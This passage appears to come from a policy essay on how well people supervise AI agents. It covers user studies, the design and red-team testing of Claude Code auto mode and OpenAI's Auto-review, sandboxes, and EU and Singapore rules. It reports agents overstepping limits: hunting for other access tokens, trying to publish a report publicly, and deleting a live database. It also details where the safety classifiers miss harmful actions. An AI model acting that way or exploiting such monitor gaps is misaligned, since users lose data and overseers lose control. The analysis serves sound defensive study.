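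For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages and averages:

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
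| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display seems to have saved some time, but it didn't help people find more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from fewer rejections of correct answers. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying, although it rests on only 11 wrongly accepted answers per display. Green ticks may have caused it. The researchers added the ticks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. A display that checked each requirement independently might do better.

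### Pauses for thought

Researchers have also tried making people stop and think before they accept an AI's suggestion, for instance by delaying it. They call such pauses cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analysed results from 199 people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and choose the best replacement for it. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right three quarters of the time.

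When the AI's advice was wrong, people who got it with an explanation found the right ingredient in 8% of cases, and people who also had to pause found it in 27%. People without any AI found it in 49% of cases, so the pauses recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

The researchers also compared people who enjoy demanding thinking with people who enjoy it less. These are their results when the AI was wrong:

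| | Found the right ingredient | Also chose the best replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoy it more, without a pause | 8% | 2% |
| Enjoy it more, with a pause | 29% | 11% |
| Enjoy it less, without a pause | 9% | 3% |
| Enjoy it less, with a pause | 26% | 6% |

On the whole task, only the more reflective group improved significantly. Buçinca and colleagues warned that a support can widen the gap between people even if it helps everyone a little. Their evidence for this is modest, because the difference between the two groups' gains (9 and 3 percentage points) could be due to chance. The two groups gained almost equally at finding the right ingredient, which is closer to what a supervisor does because it required people to notice the AI's mistake.

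Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) later tested pauses on the kind of plan that agents now produce, in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted fault, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After giving a first opinion, one group only clicked "Proceed". Another had to say what the AI must have assumed in one of its steps. A third had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed, and a fourth had to do both.

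People who got the question about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who got the what-if question, though participants found the what-if question more helpful. But neither question, alone or combined with the other, did significantly better than the "Proceed" button.

In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with the button, and people were more accurate on faulty plans than on sound ones. The raw figures show the opposite in both cases. Two such reversals suggest that the analysis may have counted mistakes as successes. If so, the question about assumptions did help, but we can't tell from the paper as it stands.

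The experiment also doesn't show whether pauses widen the gap between people. Participants who scored higher on open-minded thinking, and those who were more familiar with AI tools, were less likely to revise their first opinion after the pause. That doesn't mean the pause helped them less, since someone who was right the first time has no reason to change their mind.

Pauses can also backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research in which pauses made people rely on automation even more. It also mentions alert fatigue among doctors. If an agent asked a question before every action, people would probably start answering without thinking, as happens with permission prompts.

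Interrupting people only on subjects they don't know well might help. *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (Yang and Ma, 2026) proposes giving the model a profile of the user's strong and weak subjects. In the pilot, a model given a language-technology expert's profile intervened on 1 of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal ones. This shows that a model can follow a profile, but the pilot had no human participants to test whether people would catch more mistakes. Profiles that people fill in themselves would also reproduce their errors about their own skill, although the proposal includes comparing the profile with what the user asks.

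People may not pick the design that works best for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three with help from an AI that recommended moves, commented on the moves they proposed or acted for them. They preferred the recommendations, which left them in control, but gained most when the AI acted for them. However, the AI was better than people at the game and could not take destructive actions, such as deleting a database.

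### How an automatic check works

Claude Code's auto mode takes over most of the approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process, which works roughly like this:

1. Software scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and files, for planted instructions. If something looks suspicious, the software adds a warning to the text before the agent receives it.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules let it read and search without asking. They also allow actions that the user has approved in advance, except for very broad approvals such as permission to run any Python program.
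3. Changes to files inside the project folder go ahead too, because the user can review and undo them later.
4. A language model classifies everything else. It first gives a quick yes or no, and if the answer is to block the action, it reasons through the case before deciding.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it shuts down.

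The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps text planted in that material away from the classifier. But if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

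An agent that runs into a login error may search the computer for other access tokens without asking, which is almost exactly what happened at PocketOS. Auto mode should block this kind of action. In another example, from inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

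### Tests of auto mode

Auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 professional testers did. Other tests examined actions that agents really took, and attacks designed to get past the check:

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from ordinary work at Anthropic | Anthropic | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Anthropic | Missed 17% |
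| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Anthropic | Missed 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Apollo Research, in a pilot with Anthropic | Missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements |
| 72 attacks using planted instructions, ten attempts each | Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic | No attack succeeded |

The 17% miss rate is the best guide to everyday use, because those actions came from real sessions. But only 52 actions were tested and about 9 got through, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

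The quick first answer alone would have missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, about 21 times as many as the full process. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, then in 20,000 actions the full process would stop about 8 of the 10 harmful ones and about 80 harmless ones. Blocking those 80 is tolerable because the agent usually finds another way, and the user may never hear about it.

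Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, first shared some of its successful attacks so that Anthropic could improve the classifier. It then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement carried over to new attacks. However, the overall miss rate of 7% also includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on, and it doesn't predict the miss rate in ordinary use, where agents seldom try anything so malicious.

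The Trajectory Labs result, which appears to be the strongest of all, reflects the models' own resistance to planted instructions much more than the effect of auto mode. Trajectory Labs also tested Claude models without auto mode or any other extra protection, and only 0.09% of attacks succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks left for auto mode to prevent.

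Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session, and serious harm meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

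That difference is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used the modes for different work. The percentages also cover only sessions that Anthropic's systems flagged. If, to use made-up rates, the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Without the real flagging rates, nobody outside the company can tell which mode had less harm overall.

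### OpenAI's version

OpenAI offers a similar check, called Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. The main difference is that it steps in when Codex asks to go beyond the limits of its sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where the agent can change only certain files and has limited network access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent decides whether to approve these requests in place of a person, while the limits stay the same.

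Most actions stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves about 99% of the rest, and that Codex stops to ask a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval. As in auto mode, the reviewer tells the agent why it refused an action. OpenAI says Codex then finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases, and that the system halts the run after repeated refusals in case the agent is trying to get around the reviewer.

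OpenAI tested Auto-review on dangerous actions, using partly artificial data because such actions are rare in its employees' work. OpenAI says Auto-review did well enough on these tests for the company to start using it internally.

Trajectory Labs tested both products on the same attacks. Against Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when Auto-review was on, about 70% fewer. Auto mode couldn't show nearly as large an effect, because the attacks almost never succeeded against the models it was tested with. Anthropic paid for this test of its competitor, though the testers had refined the attacks on an older Claude model and hadn't designed them against OpenAI's models. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

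### Limiting what can go wrong

Any check will miss some harmful actions, so the damage also depends on what the agent can reach. A sandbox, a narrow access token or a spending cap doesn't require anyone to recognise a harmful action when it happens, and it works as well on the five-hundredth request of the day as on the first. In the harm formula, these limits reduce a user's exposure and the damage from each action, even if the user's catch rate stays at 5%.

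Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding, because the user has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. An agent can also still use whatever is inside the sandbox, so putting a customer database there doesn't protect it from the agent.

Making an agent's actions reversible is an easier form of protection. If an agent moves files to the bin instead of deleting them, the user can restore any it removed by mistake. Backups also help if the agent can't delete them, but at PocketOS it could.

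*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) turns these principles into instructions. It advises users to run the agent from an ordinary account without administrator rights, keep it in a sandbox, and install extensions only from the official store. It also advises them to back up important files before the agent reorganises them, and to make the agent ask before any risky step. To limit costs, it recommends prepaid credit with no credit card attached, so that the service stops when the money runs out. It mentions a simple query that cost several hundred dollars because the agent kept rereading whole files.

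The researchers also built Aegis4All, a tool that people add to OpenClaw and operate with three short commands. One scans the settings and scores them out of 100, another writes safety rules into the agent's instructions, and the third shows guides for fixing problems. When ten people without programming experience tried it, their average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30, and six fixed everything the tool recommended.

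Everyone improved, but the trial had no comparison group, and the tool scored people on the same settings they had just been told to change. Six of the seven people who basically understood the guides fixed everything, but none of the three who found them confusing did. A tool that depends on written guides may therefore be less useful to the people who most need help.

The tool also left an important weakness in place on the researchers' own Windows computer, where the agent was running with administrator rights. Aegis4All detected this but did not move the agent to an ordinary account, because that would have shut it down. The score still rose from 62.5 to 76.5. The rules the tool writes are also only text for the agent to take into account, like the safety rules that failed to protect Crane's database.

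A safe default setting avoids most of these difficulties, because people get it without reading a guide. OpenClaw versions released since around the end of March 2026 run commands in a sandbox by default, but only if the computer has the necessary software. People who haven't installed that software or updated the agent don't benefit. Zheng and colleagues also cite a study in which OpenClaw's built-in defences stopped only 17% of attacks on average across 47 scenarios, and sandbox escapes were among the most effective attacks.

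### Protections that people remove or never had

Protections get in the way, and many people turn them off. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and Anthropic found that about half of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules for allowing commands. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is almost as permissive. These users may well have only wanted to avoid approving each command by hand.

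This is a good argument for checks that seldom interrupt. A check that misses 17% of harmful actions but stays on can protect people better than one that misses 7% but annoys half its users into turning it off. If those users have no other protection, about 54% of harmful actions get through overall with the second check. OpenAI describes a similar choice for its automatic reviewer of finished code, favouring settings that give few false alarms.

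While it is on, auto mode also ignores the broadest rules that users have set. The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending private code to an outside address. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so they can't allow it by clicking "yes" out of habit.

Self-hosted agents are harder to protect this way because when someone runs a free agent such as OpenClaw on their own computer, no company can switch on an automatic check or stop them from removing one. The developers can still choose the default settings, as can cloud companies that offer one-click installation. Safe defaults from those companies would cover every customer who never opens the settings, but they would not stop a criminal, who can remove the protection.

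Automatic checks may also make people less watchful. In Yan's experiment, people with a partly automated list of approvals were no stricter than people who reviewed everything. When auto mode stops after repeated blocks and prompts the user, the user may not have looked at the agent for hours, and has to judge an action just when the agent has been having problems.

How much this matters depends on how well the person was supervising before. Suppose a careful reviewer stops 95 of 100 harmful actions without help, and the automatic check stops 83. If she leaves everything to the check, 17 get through instead of 5. To do as well as before, she has to catch at least 12 of the 17 that the check misses, and those may be the hardest to spot. Someone who stops only 14 of 100, as the professional testers did, is much better off with the check even if they stop reviewing entirely. Anthropic calls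 auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

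## Employer duties, legal rules and graded access

Careful human review depends on someone choosing careful people and giving them enough time. An institution can do this by selecting and equipping its supervisors. It can also hold a person or company responsible for the damage an agent does, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Or it can limit who may do what with an agent, so that less depends on each person's skill or goodwill.

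### What EU law requires of employers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them in their work. The Act's first formal amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They weakened the duty most directly about people's skills.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. It now requires them to "take measures to support" its development, and they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duty was relaxed because a strict one didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. That concern is fair,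 and few employers could have proved that their staff knew enough, since most measures of AI literacy are self-ratings. But an employer can probably now comply by holding a course that doesn't help anyone catch more faults.

The wording of the rules on supervision itself, Articles 14 and 26, stayed the same, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. These rules cover only high-risk systems, a legal category that depends largely on what a system is for. Sorting job applications and assessing people's credit are examples. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can:

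- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it comes to a safe stop.

This is close to Passi and Singh's list of knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention, but it has no measure of success. Article 15 requires providers to declare how accurate the system is, but Article 14 doesn't require them to declare how many of its errors a typical overseer catches. A provider can add a stop button and a warning about over-reliance without knowing whether either helps. A stop button would not have helped at PocketOS, because nobody could have pressed it within nine seconds.

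The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. If each of them caught 60% of false matches and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 84%. The gain would be smaller if both found the same faces difficult, or if each relied on the other to check carefully.

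Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

Suppose these duties applied to the firm that lost £40,000 because somebody approved an agent's reply to a supplier. The firm would have broken Article 26 if it had assigned the trainee to supervise the agent, because the trainee lacked the competence. Assigning the contractor would also have broken it, because the contractor had neither the time nor the authority to check properly. But the sales manager had the competence and the authority, so the firm could have met its duties and still lost the money. The Act addresses problems of ability and circumstances much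 better than problems of willingness.

An agent that drafts letters to suppliers is probably not a high-risk system, so Articles 14 and 26 wouldn't apply. They can become applicable if an employer changes an agent's purpose. If a firm uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, the law may treat the firm as the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

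The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The duty to support AI literacy already applies.

People who use AI for purely personal activities have no duties as deployers under the Act, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The Act also exempts most free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. A person who runs OpenClaw at home to sort the family's email would therefore normally fall outside the Act, as would the developers who released it for free.

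### Singapore's guidance for AI agents

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) specifically for agents. It launched the framework in January and updated it in May. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

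The framework recommends that organisations first limit an agent's tools and access, and decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. It suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and acknowledges that nobody can continuously watch every agent in a large organisation. Employers should tell users what the agent can do, which data it can reach and what the users are responsible for. They should also train staff to oversee agents without losing the basic skills of their trade.

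| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary |
| Systems covered by the advice or rules on oversight | High-risk AI | AI agents in any organisation |
| Who should oversee | People with competence, training, authority and support | People with training in overseeing agents |
| When a person must approve | Before acting on a remote biometric match | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions |
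| How to check that oversight works | No specific measure in Articles 14 and 26 | Regular audits, override rates and response times |
| Start date for oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2026 |

The advice on checking whether oversight works is the most useful addition. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May update recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. If a clerk typically approves requests after two seconds, but reading one takes twenty, the employer knows that the clerk isn't reading them. A response after forty seconds is less informative, because the clerk may have been reading or on the phone.

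Override rates are even harder to interpret. A clerk who overrides 3% of requests may be careful if 3% are wrong, but careless if 10% are. Rewarding overrides could also encourage bad corrections like those at KPMG. Planted errors make an audit more informative.

Neither set of rules settles how an organisation should divide the work. Passi and Singh recommend naming in advance who may halt an agent, revoke its credentials or require it to repeat a task. They want employers to count checking as part of the job and allow time for it. They also advise organisations to insist on access to incident logs before adopting an agent, because a vendor may be unwilling to hand over the logs after something goes wrong. A large hospital can probably negotiate such terms, but a car rental company with ten employees will usually have to accept the vendor's contract.

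### Who answers for the damage

Passi and Singh take the phrase "moral crumple zone" from a 2019 article by Madeleine Clare Elish. It compares a blamed supervisor to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. OpenAI told users of its agent mode that "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before important actions and they can stop it at any time. Passi and Singh object that this arrangement makes users the safety mechanism without giving them what they need to supervise well. A user who approves the 300th prompt of the day has formally made a decision, but the product's designers chose how many prompts to show and what to put in them.

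Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, give further reasons why it is hard to hold anyone responsible. Many people contribute to what an agent does, it acts faster than anyone can intervene, and the law mostly developed for decisions that humans make one after another. They also warn against blaming a failure, such as the deletion of a live database, on the agent's autonomy, because people designed its training, set its permissions and chose to use it. By this argument, users aren't automatically to blame, but they may share responsibility if, like Crane, they left a powerful token where the agent could find it.

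If the vendor had to pay for every loss, however, users would have less reason to take care. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a shop's agent pays supplier invoices and loses £1,000 a year through duplicate payments. The vendor could add an automatic check that prevents 80% of the losses and costs £50 a year per customer. The shop owner could also look through the payments, which would take £50 worth of her time and prevent half of whatever losses remain. If both sides care only about their own costs, the result depends on who pays for the losses:

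| Who pays for the losses | Vendor adds the check | Owner looks through payments | Yearly cost of losses and precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the owner | No | Yes | £550 |
| Always the vendor | Yes | No | £250 |
| The vendor if it left out the check, otherwise the owner | Yes | Yes | £200 |

The numbers are invented, and different ones could make blaming the owner cheaper than blaming the vendor. But whenever both sides can prevent harm at a reasonable price, a rule that completely excuses either one will let some preventable harm happen. The owner might pressure the vendor by buying a safer product, but only if she can tell which product is safer. People in Anthropic's office market didn't notice that weaker agents had got them worse prices.

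Moral hazard is also less of a worry when money doesn't fully repair the loss. Crane would still have had a strong reason to protect his database if someone else had paid the bill, because he also had to restore service and risked losing customers. Users have much less at stake when the damage falls on strangers.

Courts have so far dealt more with chatbots than with agents, but the same question arises. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, and ordered it to pay the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees.

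This is a sensible rule for customers, who can't inspect a company's software and shouldn't have to work out which supplier caused the mistake. It would let a driver whose reservation vanished seek compensation from the rental company. The rule doesn't determine how the rental company, PocketOS, Railway, Cursor and Anthropic would divide the cost, which would depend largely on their contracts. This tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

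The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses part of the problem. It treats software as a product, so a manufacturer may have to compensate people for damage that a defect causes, even if they can't prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, so users still have some reason to take care. The directive covers destroyed private data but not data that people use professionally, so it wouldn't have helped a business like PocketOS. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. As Medsker and Virmani note, the EU has withdrawn a separate proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove.

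### Access by identity, age and role

Liability applies only after someone is harmed, and it has little effect on people who can't pay or can't be traced. Graded access restricts an ability before any harm occurs, and lets some people use more of it than others.

OpenAI began piloting a scheme of this kind for cybersecurity in February 2026, as described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. Once users verify their identity, the models refuse fewer of their requests for work such as finding security flaws. According to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI began expanding the scheme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with several tiers of access. Those in the highest tiers can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that can analyse a program without its source code. This helps defenders examine suspicious files, but attackers can also use it to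 look for a way into someone else's software.

OpenAI first gave this model to a limited group of security companies, organisations and researchers it had vetted. It may restrict access for customers whose use it can't see, such as those who have arranged for it not to keep their data. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them.

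An identity check does more to discourage deliberate misuse than to screen out people who can't supervise an agent. People who have given their real name have more to lose if they attack someone, and the company can close their account. But a thief with stolen documents may still get through, and so may an honest engineer who never reads what the agent is about to do. Crane could easily have proved his identity. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how much misuse the scheme has prevented.

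Age limits are simpler. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms required users to be at least 18, while OpenAI accepted minors from age 13 with a parent's permission. There are good reasons to protect children from agents that can spend money or make agreements in their name, but age is a crude measure of skill. Adults aged 55 to 65 did worst in the OECD's tests of adaptive problem solving, but a maximum age for using agents would exclude many capable people.

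Employers can make finer distinctions because they know what each person does. In Claude Code, an administrator can prevent everyone in the organisation from using the mode that skips permission checks. A firm can let a new bookkeeper's agent read the accounts but not change them, and let an experienced colleague's agent prepare payments. These controls work best if the employer bases them on how well people check the agent's work rather than on seniority, since a senior manager may know the accounts less well than the bookkeeper and have less time to read them.

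### What a licence test would have to measure

A user licence would make access depend on a test of skill. The EU already does this for drones, letting people fly the lightest ones without a test but requiring an online exam for most heavier ones. For agents, a licence could be required only for powerful permissions, such as paying from a company account or changing a live database, so anyone could still use an agent to draft an email.

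A product could also give an agent more autonomy in steps, as its user shows they can supervise it. IMDA's framework describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every step to one who only observes and may check the record afterwards. It offers these levels as design choices for organisations, but a product could let each user progress through them. The business owner with 600 messages might start by approving every reply. Once she had caught most of the mistakes planted in a set of drafts, the agent could answer routine messages without her approval. It could go back to asking if she later began to miss mistakes.

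Either scheme would have to measure whether a person can set sensible limits, notice faults and intervene in time. The test would need realistic tasks with known faults, because a multiple-choice exam can't show these abilities.

Such a test would have to be long to be reliable. Suppose the aim is to pass people who catch 80% of faults and fail people who catch 50%. In the table, each candidate reviews equal numbers of sound and faulty pieces of work. Each review takes eight minutes, about as long as programmers spent on tasks with silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. The error rates assume that all the faults are equally hard to catch and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the next.

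| Faults in the test | Faults needed to pass | Weaker candidates who pass | Stronger candidates who fail | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 12% | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 40 | 26 | 4% | 1% | 10 hours 40 minutes |

The faults also have to come from the kind of work the person will supervise. An accountant who notices a misplaced insurance payment may miss an error in a timetable program, so one general licence would be weak evidence that someone could supervise either job. Even within programming, some faults are far harder to notice than others, so examiners could greatly change the pass rate by choosing different faults.

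Attention is harder still to test. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, a realistic test with ten harmful requests would need 20,000 requests and take about 111 hours at 20 seconds each. Examiners would have to make harmful requests much more common, but people may then pay more attention than they do at work. Candidates will probably also try harder because they know they are being tested.

A pass would also go out of date. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, agents a year after the test will manage tasks about ten times as long. People would need to retake the test, or their employer would need to keep checking how well they catch planted faults. The second option seems better because it measures both what people can do and what they do in their normal work.

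### Objections to licensing

These difficulties support the objection that tests may not predict how well people supervise. Self-ratings have a poor record, and standard measures of skill didn't identify the KPMG employees who made the agent's work worse. Supporters of a licence can reply that a sample of the actual work should predict better than a questionnaire. That is plausible but unproven. An employer could test a group of staff, give them all the same access for six months whatever their score, and count how many planted faults each person catches. If those who passed catch no more than those who failed, the test only adds cost and false confidence.

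A licence might also shut out people with little schooling. Adults whose parents had less education score lower on problem solving on average, and people with low incomes can less easily afford a fee or a day off work. The people shut out may also benefit most from AI's help, as in Riedl and Weidmann's experiment. The EU's lawmakers considered a duty to ensure AI literacy too heavy for many small firms, and a licence would be much heavier.

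Practical tests could make licensing fairer, because education didn't predict how well people led teams of AI agents in Weidmann, Xu and Deming's experiment. People who fail could still use an agent in a sandbox, with reversible actions and a spending limit. This would remove much of the unfairness if the restricted version is good enough for everyday tasks, but not if it is so limited that only licence holders can compete for work.

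Openly released models are a problem for any scheme that relies on the model's developer. A person can download one, connect it to OpenClaw and ignore the licence. The attackers whom Britain's NCSC warned about were already using cheap open models. OpenAI's identity checks can still slow down criminals who want its most capable models, but they don't affect someone who only needs a weaker one.

Control over the model matters less for careless use, because an agent usually needs access to a system that another organisation runs. A bank can require the account holder to confirm large payments on a separate device, whatever software prepared them. A hosting company can refuse to delete a live database until a person confirms it. Such rules would also cover home-made agents, and nobody would need a licence to benefit from them. They do not protect files on the user's own computer, and they may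 fail if the agent can also control the device used for confirmation.

Some people would object to a licence even if the test were accurate and free. Adults may climb mountains and make bad investments, so it isn't obvious why they should need permission to give an agent access to their own photographs. OpenAI makes a related point about security work, writing that it doesn't consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The usual reply is that people are free to risk only their own losses. Crane's customers hadn't agreed to give an agent access to their reservations, and a payroll clerk who trusts an agent too much risks other people's wages.

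This reply justifies restrictions on agents that handle other people's money or data, but it is a weak argument for licensing private use. Private use can still put others at risk, since an inbox contains other people's messages and an attacker can use a hijacked computer against strangers. People can accept a risk only if they know about it, and many of those who queued for OpenClaw may not have known how weak its default settings were. A clear warning and safer settings would respect their choice better than an exam, and would take them a few minutes instead of a day.
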